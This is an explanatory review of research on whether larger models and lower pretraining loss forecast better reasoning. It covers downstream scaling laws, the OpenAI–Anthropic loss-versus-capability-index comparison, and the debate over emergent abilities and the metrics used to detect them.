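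Reasoning peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this dataset. Adding experts beyond that size helped the models store facts but made them worse at mathematics. At the same loss, models with more active parameters, which use more computation per token, reasoned better. Large commercial models may avoid the decline. Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, so the decline shouldn't affect it if the same threshold holds at that scale.

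In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a U-shape in a more artificial setting. They trained small models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people, places and other things, then tested them on missing facts that followed from the others. For instance, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Larger models fitted the training facts better, but beyond a certain size they did worse on the missing ones.

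The revised version of the paper, originally titled *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, gives a narrower answer than that title might suggest. The U-shape appears only after very long training, when larger models overfit, meaning they fit the training facts so closely that they get worse at inferring others. If researchers compare the models at each one's best point in training, the larger ones do as well as the smaller ones, so the extra parameters neither help nor hurt on that particular graph.

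The smallest sufficient model was larger for more complex graphs, such as those with more facts or more kinds of relation. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by the information that a random walk through the graph produces at each step, multiplied by the number of people, places and things in it. Each additional bit required about 124 more parameters, which is 0.008 bits per parameter. Earlier work had estimated that models can memorise about 2 bits per parameter, but the two studies define information differently, so the ratio doesn't show how much harder reasoning is than recall. Ordinary text contains far more facts and kinds of relation than these graphs, so this result gives no reason to expect a limit at any model size now in use.

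Two kinds of reasoning can also respond differently to the same change in model size. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained tiny networks on compositional and analogical reasoning. Compositional reasoning chains known facts together, while analogical reasoning matches roles across two domains, such as the Sun's role in the solar system and the proton's in an atom. Compositional reasoning improved steadily with width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network. Analogical reasoning almost never appeared at a width of 64, appeared more often at 128 and 256, and became harder to learn again at 512.

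Deeper networks also seemed to get worse at analogies, but they did well once the team adjusted their learning rate. The decline at a width of 512 may have a similar cause. Keeping the training settings the same so that only size changes may therefore leave larger models with settings that don't suit them.

### Systematic and random errors

Size also affects how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked Qwen3 models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts:

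Error = bias² + variance

Bias is systematic error, such as choosing the same wrong option every time. Variance is random error, where the answer changes from one attempt to the next. The team called variance's share of total error "error-incoherence".

Larger models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. The random share of the error shrank with size on easy questions but stayed about the same or grew on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. This share can grow even when random error falls. If systematic error falls from 0.30 to 0.12 and random error from 0.10 to 0.08, the total halves while the random share rises from 25% to 40%. The same pattern was clearer in small transformers that the team trained to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step. As those models grew, they learned where the procedure was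 heading faster than they learned to follow it consistently.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini, random error fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but systematic error didn't change. So some of the errors a larger model still makes on hard questions may take less compute to fix with more attempts than with more parameters. This works only where a model can try again, which it often can't when its actions have lasting effects.

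### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the strongest commercial ones, and results from small models can fail to hold for models little more than twice as large. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared how many times to repeat a limited training set. Repeating the data 36 times gave a lower loss than 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but a higher loss for one with 80 million. The exact turning points in the studies of analogies and knowledge graphs are therefore weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

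The broader split between knowledge and reasoning has better support in large models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V4 model in a large Pro version and a smaller Flash version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Pro was far ahead on knowledge tests, as the company expected given Pro's larger parameter count, but that Flash at its highest reasoning effort still beat the previous best open model on mathematics and code. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) cites DeepSeek's description of Flash as close to Pro in reasoning when Flash has a larger thinking budget, though still behind on some complex agent tasks. These comparisons don't isolate size because reasoning effort also varies, but they fit what Roberts and colleagues found in much smaller models.

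Even the knowledge gap later closed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a newer base model, trained on more diverse data and with far fewer active parameters, matched Pro's base model on DeepSeek's own tests, including those of world knowledge.

When the data and training recipe are fixed, extra parameters mostly let a model store more facts and follow a procedure for longer before it makes a mistake. The gains shrink as models grow, but none of these studies finds a size at which they stop for well-trained models. A larger frontier model will probably reason better than a smaller one trained with the same recipe. How much better is hard to forecast from parameter count, because no laboratory has published a matched series of models at that scale, and a new recipe can improve reasoning more than doubling the parameters does.

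## Does a lower loss forecast better reasoning?

Among models with similar training, the one with the lower loss usually reasons better, which is why developers watch loss closely. Predicting a model's score on a particular test from its loss is much harder. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, which was nearly all of the improvement in some recent OpenAI models.

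### From compute to loss to score

Before paying for a large training run, a developer wants to know what the finished model will be able to do. The equations used to forecast this are called downstream scaling laws, because they predict scores on tasks that come after pretraining. The usual forecast has two steps. The developer first predicts the large model's loss from smaller models, with an equation like Chinchilla's. The developer then uses models that have already been tested to fit a curve that converts loss into a test score, and reads off the score at the predicted loss.

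For a multiple-choice test this curve is usually S-shaped, because weak models score about as well as guessing and no model can score above 100%. A common form is:

Score = g + (100 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

Here g is the score from guessing, L is the loss, m is the loss at which a model scores halfway between guessing and perfect, and k sets how steep the curve is. An invented test might have four options per question, so that g = 25, with m = 0.8 and k = 10.

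| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26% |
| 1.0 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 91% |
| 0.4 | 99% |

The loss falls by 0.2 each time, but the score rises by about 8 points at either end and 29 in the middle. Errors in the predicted loss also matter most in the middle, where an error of 0.05 moves the predicted score by about 9 points. A team whose models all score 25% or 26% can hardly estimate m, so it doesn't know when the score will start to climb.

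OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of this kind, though it predicted scores directly from compute, without using loss as a middle step. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate. The logarithm makes differences between weak models easier to see, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is ten times better than one that needs ten thousand, although both look like failures on an ordinary test.

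OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a very accurate forecast for one group and describes the forecasts for the other five as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The report also shows that extending a trend can mislead. Larger models had been doing worse on Hindsight Neglect, a test that asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

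Meta used both steps to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice set of difficult school science questions (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The team first used training runs of up to 10²² FLOP to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, rather than on general text. The largest Llama 3 model used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of those runs, and the forecast score was only slightly too low. But the second step didn't rely on small models alone, because the team fitted its S-shaped curve partly to the older and much larger Llama 2 models.

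Broader evidence also links loss to ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite several studies in which models with the same loss tended to get the same scores, whether they had reached that loss with more parameters or more text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared about thirty public models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) and found a correlation of about −0.95 between loss and average benchmark scores. They measured loss per character, which removes the effect of different tokenizers, and they matched the text to the ability, using code for programming and mathematical papers for mathematics.

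### How often does a simple forecast work?

Less than half the time, in the largest check of individual tasks. Lourie and colleagues went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The 2024 study proposed that a score follows a simple curve:

y = a × e^(c × x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit for each task. If the equation holds, plotting the score against the exponential term gives a straight line, which is easy to extend. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit for 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, as loss fell, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to classify.

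The 39% figure is a little harsh as a measure of the two-step method. Lourie and colleagues counted tasks with an S-shaped curve as irregular because such a curve is hard to extend from its flat part, but Meta's method is designed for such curves. Small models also score close to chance on many tasks, so some of the missing trends might appear in larger models. Gadre and colleagues had also found single tasks hard to predict, and got clearer trends by averaging over many. But a developer who cares about one ability, such as finding security flaws, can't use an average over dozens of others.

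More worryingly, the trends can reverse depending on which text researchers use to measure loss, and they have to choose some shared text to compare models trained on different data. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mix. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better for a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did better for a given loss on computer code. A likely reason is that C4's makers removed nearly all code from it, so a model trained on C4 predicts code badly relative to how well it handles English.

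Small differences in setup mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that Gadre's team and a second team had both used, and the trends visibly differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's models but followed a clean curve in the second team's. Gadre's team had offered fewer answer options per question, and the model designs also differed. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, the second team's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses; a wider range brought the trend back. So a missing trend is sometimes a fault of the experiment, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may fix some of these problems.

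### Why multiple-choice scores drift away from loss

Rylan Schaeffer, Hailey Schoelkopf and colleagues, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced one reason that benchmark scores are hard to predict. They started with the quantity that scaling laws predict well and followed each calculation that turns it into a score.

A common way to run a multiple-choice test on a language model is to look at how probable the model finds each option as the next piece of text. The calculation then goes as follows:

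1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could possibly write next.
2. Undo the logarithm to get the probability itself.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. Give the model one mark if the correct answer has the largest share, and zero otherwise.

The first two steps involve only the correct answer. The third also involves the wrong ones, and a scaling law for loss has no term for them. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the three wrong ones 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The correct answer has half of the total, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 4%, but gives one of the wrong ones 5% and the other two 0.5% each. Its loss on the correct answer has improved from 3.9 to 3.2, but that answer's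 share has dropped to 40% and the model gets the question wrong. This could easily happen on a well-written test, since the wrong options are meant to sound plausible and a better language model may give them higher probabilities too.

Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team tested five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters on twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between the result and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Undoing the logarithm did not change the ranking of models. After the third step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the all-or-nothing scoring in the fourth step lowered the share again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

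A score with partial credit did not solve the problem. The team tried the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from giving 100% to the correct option, and it did no better than the share in step three. Like that share, it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, so the information has already been lost. The team suggests forecasting those probabilities as well, which would need separate scaling laws.

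These results are for single questions. Over a whole benchmark, some of the unpredictable changes cancel out, which may be why Meta could forecast the total score on ARC Challenge although most of its individual questions are hard to forecast. The explanation also covers only multiple-choice tests. A model writing out a solution to a mathematics problem has no list of wrong options, but it may need to get many steps in a row right, and average loss can't be used to predict which step will fail.

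Average loss can hide a large improvement on a small share of tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand can be predicted only by reasoning, such as the output of a program that appears earlier in the text. If a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 10% to giving them 90%, its average loss falls by only about 0.002. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could produce the same fall.

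### Can better predictors fix this?

Better forecasting methods help, mostly by using more information than a single average loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a series of small models with about 1% of the compute used for two target models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used the small models to predict the target models' loss on each task, then predicted task scores from that loss. The predictions came within 2 points of both models' scores on four multiple-choice tasks. Tasks whose scores fluctuated more during training were harder to predict.

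*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) adds prompt length to training compute as a predictor of task scores. The prompt may include worked examples. The equation multiplies the two terms, so a long prompt can't make up for a very weak model. It matched results on arithmetic, common sense and translation, and continued to work for prompts longer than those used to fit it. The team fitted it only to versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, so how well it transfers to very different models is an open question.

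*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026, by Hu, Lourie, Cho and others) uses a neural network instead of a formula to forecast the scores of other neural networks. Its inputs are a model's accuracy so far on a task and the losses on individual tokens, instead of their average. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by about 2.0 points on average, against 3.3 for an S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families and tasks it had not seen in training. The improvement over the curve suggests that the average loss leaves out information that the individual losses contain.

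All of these methods need a test whose scores they can forecast, and most need models that already do somewhat better than chance on it. They also mainly forecast the scores of pretrained models, while the systems people use go through a lot of further training.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that show how much the further training matters. Pachocki published a chart of OpenAI's losses, and on 4 December Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve and both companies' model scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

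The index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI built to combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to assign each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the difference between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the organisation, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, and its scores should not be compared directly with Epoch's public ones.

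The table gives the pairs from Kaplan's reply as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), from the Chinese column 极客慢生活, gives the same figures, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the same four index scores. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models. The three have almost the same loss because OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

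GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3, so ranking them by loss puts them in the wrong order. However, o3 is a reasoning model, while GPT-4.5 and its closest match in the table, GPT-4o, are not. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its index score is 10 points higher, as one would expect if loss forecasts ability among models with similar training after pretraining. This is only one pair, and GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, so some of the 10 points may come from better methods after pretraining.

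Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, oaoage reports, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss and score have also moved together at times. An internal model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than Anthropic's earlier models and scored clearly higher than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心.

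The 0.002 gap in loss between o1 and o3 is probably within the measurement error, because OpenAI's test set is small, as thezvi notes. He also mentions that the longer comparison may be distorted because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits text into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same text, an equally good model would have a loss about 5% higher per token, or 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, that increase would hide an improvement larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

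### How much does loss explain on its own?

Between 2022 and 2026, newer models had both lower loss and better later training, so a chart of one company's models can't separate the effects of loss, later training and release date. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate them using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Because the models are open, Ivanov could measure the loss of all their base models on the same text, written after their training data ended, and adjust for their tokenizers.

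The analysis predicts each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and the finished model's release date, which together account for 90% of the variation in scores. At equal loss, a model released a year later scores about 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by about 13.3 points a year over the same period, so roughly half of that progress would have happened with no change in loss, and the other half came with better text prediction.

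Ivanov also tested researcher Toby Ord's objection to OpenAI's data. OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss could fall without a matching gain elsewhere. Ivanov measured loss separately on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the result hardly changed. This is reassuring after the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found. Today's developers mostly train on broad mixes that include a lot of code, which may be why the choice of text matters less for their models. Individual datasets agreed less well than the three larger mixes, so relying on a single small test set is still risky.

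Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov fitted the equation to results that were already known. The equation also uses release date as a proxy for everything that changed outside pretraining, from reinforcement learning to longer answers. Ivanov doubts that the 52% figure necessarily applies to closed models, and comparing GPT-4o with o3 suggests that the share from outside pretraining was much larger in some periods.

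### Does loss track the deepest gains?

Pachocki thinks a lower loss does forecast better reasoning, and Kaplan's pairs don't refute this. He says AI developers use many techniques, but most only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He describes the predictor as a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, a computer can store that token in 3 bits, so better predictions make shorter files. As OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, the size to which its models could compress the test code fell from about 1.43 bits per token to 1.10.

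A model trained to compress text may learn to reason because some text is hard to compress without reasoning. For example, a model can better predict the last line of a proof if it can follow the argument. Once a model has learned the common patterns of grammar and style, more of the remaining improvement may have to come from cases like this. On this view, reinforcement learning made o3 so much better than GPT-4o because it developed a reasoning ability that was already partly there.

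杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, summarises the abilities that Pachocki links to each level of loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason well enough in a chain of thought to make the later o-series models possible. Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics came at losses below 0.8, and the model at 0.76 solved problems that had been open for years. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes the same progression. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is struck by how well loss still tracks the performance people notice in real use, even though it measures prediction rather than success at tasks.

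The history fits Pachocki's claim, but it is weak evidence that loss was the cause. The models at 0.76 also received far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4 did, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how they would have done without it. A direct test would give base models with different losses identical reinforcement learning and compare how much each one improved. Ivanov's regression, a rough substitute, suggests that a lower loss still helps among reasoning models.

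Kaplan accepts loss as a forecast of a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to treating it as a measure of the finished system, partly because a developer can raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. The two companies' practical disagreement is over whether laboratories should use loss to set common limits on AI development. Pachocki proposes this, but Kaplan considers loss inadequate without other measures.

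*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself concedes. Two of them are that loss has no direct link to tests that people can act on, and that its floor is unknown, which makes it hard to say how big an improvement is. A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 removes about 13% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but about 27% if the floor is 0.65. 杨 reports that Pachocki expects small falls near the floor to bring very large gains in intelligence.

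Even an exact forecast of future losses would leave open the most important question, which is what capabilities will appear at each loss. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted this applies to Pachocki's list too, since Pachocki matched abilities to losses after his company had seen the models. For the next range, about 0.68 to 0.70, Pachocki expects what overfeed.news calls "further transformative capabilities" but doesn't name them, and by 杨's account he thinks people may not have tests for them yet. Losses could reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's losses have been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

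The two-step forecast can't fill this gap, because its second step requires earlier models' scores on the same task. Before any model had solved an open problem in mathematics, every score was zero, so researchers had no curve for predicting the loss at which a model would solve the first one.

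## Do reasoning abilities appear suddenly?

Scores on some reasoning tests jump as models grow. This is often partly because the scoring gives no credit for nearly correct answers, and a finer measure shows steady progress. But researchers have usually found the finer measure only after the ability had appeared, so such measures have been less useful for predicting the next jump.

### The curves that started the argument

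*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, in which models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute rose by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their jump came at 68 billion parameters.

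Another example was Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected the problem was that it predicts text from left to right, and suggested training a model that reads in both directions. But Google's later PaLM model, which also works from left to right and has 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing. Predicting from GPT-3's results that larger models of this kind would keep failing would have been wrong. However, the next smaller PaLM model had used only about an eighth as much compute, so the improvement between the two may have been gradual.

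The model size at which abilities appeared also changed when the training changed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their claim, which is that a test that accepts only exactly correct answers can hide steady improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores were flat. They thought this only partly explained the jumps, because some jumps occurred on tests where the model picks a category, and because one couldn't tell from the falling loss when the score would start to rise.

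### Twenty steps that must all be right

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed that objection into a full explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with model size. If the test requires all L tokens of the answer to be right, the score is roughly p^L. If the test counts wrong tokens instead, the result is roughly L × (1 − p), which changes smoothly with p.

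The ten-step problem described earlier follows the same arithmetic. The table extends it to 20 steps and compares all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 20 | Whole task right | Length of task done half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 18 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | 69 steps |

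With partial credit, the model improves from 16 correct steps out of 20 to 19.8, but with all-or-nothing scoring it goes from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. A small test makes the change look even sharper, because a model that gets 80% of steps right would score exactly zero on a test of 100 such problems almost a third of the time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored slightly above chance. They also found that over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities Wei had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and picking the best option. Finally,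 they deliberately created a jump in small image networks whose errors fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the images that a network reproduced within a fixed margin of error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and explicitly allows that language models may have real ones. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The experiments better support the paper's narrower claim, because they covered only arithmetic in one family of models and some multiple-choice tasks in another, and used published scores for the rest.

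### Are the steps independent?

The table assumes that a model is equally accurate at every step and that one mistake doesn't affect the next. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledged that this is untrue of real models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made the same assumptions to derive the formula behind the table's last column:

Length = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

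They then tested the assumptions with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list that gave every word a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it saw one word, looked up that word's number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns dropped as the task went on.

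To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns given to the model. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as they put more wrong answers into the record. A model trained to predict likely text may continue a pattern of its own mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but their accuracy still fell when the record contained mistakes. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions did not fall, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely text, or they may have ignored the earlier turns, since they worked through each new turn without referring to them.

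Because accuracy falls as a task gets longer, an estimate based on a model's first-step accuracy is too high for a 20-step task. An estimate based on its average accuracy is too low, because mistakes cluster. Suppose a model averages one mistake per 20 steps. If its mistakes are independent, 36% of its 20-step attempts are flawless. If an attempt that goes wrong contains four mistakes on average, only a quarter of attempts go wrong and 75% are flawless. A model that notices and fixes its mistakes can succeed even more often. The exact percentages in the table are therefore unreliable for any particular model, but small gains in accuracy per step can still produce large gains on long tasks.

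A change in how a model works can also make its performance jump, even if its size stays the same. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100.

### What a smoother score leaves open

A person who asks a model for a working program or a correct proof usually needs the whole thing. A program with one wrong line may be worthless even if the other 19 lines are right. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point against the mirage argument, noting that the measure people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists thought the mirage argument did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

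A smooth measure of progress can help people anticipate a jump in ability only if they know about the measure beforehand. If they discover it afterward, it can still explain the jump. For addition, counting correct digits is an obvious measure. For finding a security flaw or proving a new theorem, nobody has a reference answer to compare against token by token, and it may not be clear which smaller skills are holding the model back.

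Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored MMLU and a similar Chinese test, C-Eval, by the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and found that scores still stayed flat before rising. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as in the multiple-choice forecasts discussed earlier, the wrong options can affect these scores and hide steady progress on the correct answer.

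By late 2026 the two sides had moved closer together, but *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that smoother scores remove some of the jumps but not all. One remaining kind appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. The trained models can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without, while the average over many runs rises gradually.

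The survey also describes a proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) to call an ability emergent only if the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description of its workings can predict what it does. A sudden jump in a score would be neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Researchers have not yet applied this test to most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list.

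### Detecting an ability before it is visible

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method for detecting successes too rare for an ordinary test to pick up. A model attempts a problem until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times, and its score is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts scores 0.002%.

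They expected the success rate to follow this curve:

P = e^(−c × N^(−α))

P is the probability of success, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for the task. If the curve is right, plotting log(−log P) against log N gives a straight line. The team fitted the curve to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, the set of programming exercises, the best prediction was 5.987% and the true rate was 5.990%. The close match was partly luck, since the same method predicted 0.31% on a game of guessing films from emoji, where the true rate was 0.26%.

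Some tasks didn't follow the line. On five of eight tests that asked models to pick up deliberately odd patterns from examples, improvement sped up as models grew. Needing many correct steps can't explain this. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the curve above, the whole task should improve more slowly than the curve predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits progress. They suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that starts out weak but improves faster can overtake the others. This fits their data, but they describe their check of this idea as superficial. If they are right, even a very precise early trend can lead to wrong predictions, because it may reflect a mechanism that larger models stop relying on.

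PassUntil works only where a computer can check the answers and guessing almost never succeeds. On a test with four options, the 25% that a model gets by guessing hides any small improvement. PassUntil also needs a very large number of attempts when successes are extremely rare. A proof checker could check a million attempts at an open problem, but if the success rate were one in a billion, the score would probably still be zero.

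Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, to predict when an ability would appear. A model that is still guessing on a task may start to improve after fine-tuning, and with more examples, even weaker models improve. They fine-tuned partly trained versions of an open 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and found the pretraining loss at which improvement began for each number. They then extended the trend back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability appeared.

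In some cases, researchers could predict the ability from models trained with a quarter of the compute it required. That fourfold gap gives useful warning for one training run, but it is smaller than the eightfold gap between the two PaLM models. An error of 0.1 in loss can also matter a lot, because in the Chinchilla table a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only 0.13. The method needs training examples for the task, so it can't be used for anything that people can't yet do themselves.

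Du and colleagues looked for thresholds in loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. On eight of their twelve tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in both languages), models of every size scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Small models could cross this threshold too if they trained for long enough.

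A developer who knows such a threshold can forecast when the next model will cross it, because loss is predictable. But the 2.2 threshold applies to one collection of text and one tokenizer, and the team found it only because some of its models had already crossed it.

### Why complex skills may arrive together

One explanation for sudden abilities, proposed by Michaud and colleagues, is that language consists of many small, separate skills that a network either has or hasn't learned. A larger network learns more of these skills, so it is more likely to have every one a complex task requires. If there are enough skills, the average loss can fall smoothly even though each skill is learned suddenly. Performance on a particular task could then jump when the network learns the last missing skill, and changing the scoring method would not remove that jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo call this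 a very interesting hypothesis that needs more study.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) reach a related conclusion from the scaling laws. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random combination of basic skills, and that a model's avoidable loss reflects how often it fails to apply them. Under these assumptions, halving the avoidable loss lets a model use pairs of skills about as well as it previously used single ones. For instance, if its success rate on each skill rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on two together is about 90%. Halving the loss again extends this to groups of four.

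The number of possible groups of skills grows very quickly with the number of skills in each group, so most groups could never have appeared in the training text. A small increase in size could give a model many new abilities without it learning any new basic skill. Complex abilities would then seem to appear together, but this explanation assumes that skills combine at random. Real tasks often need particular skills in a set order, and a single weak skill could limit performance on every task that depends on it.

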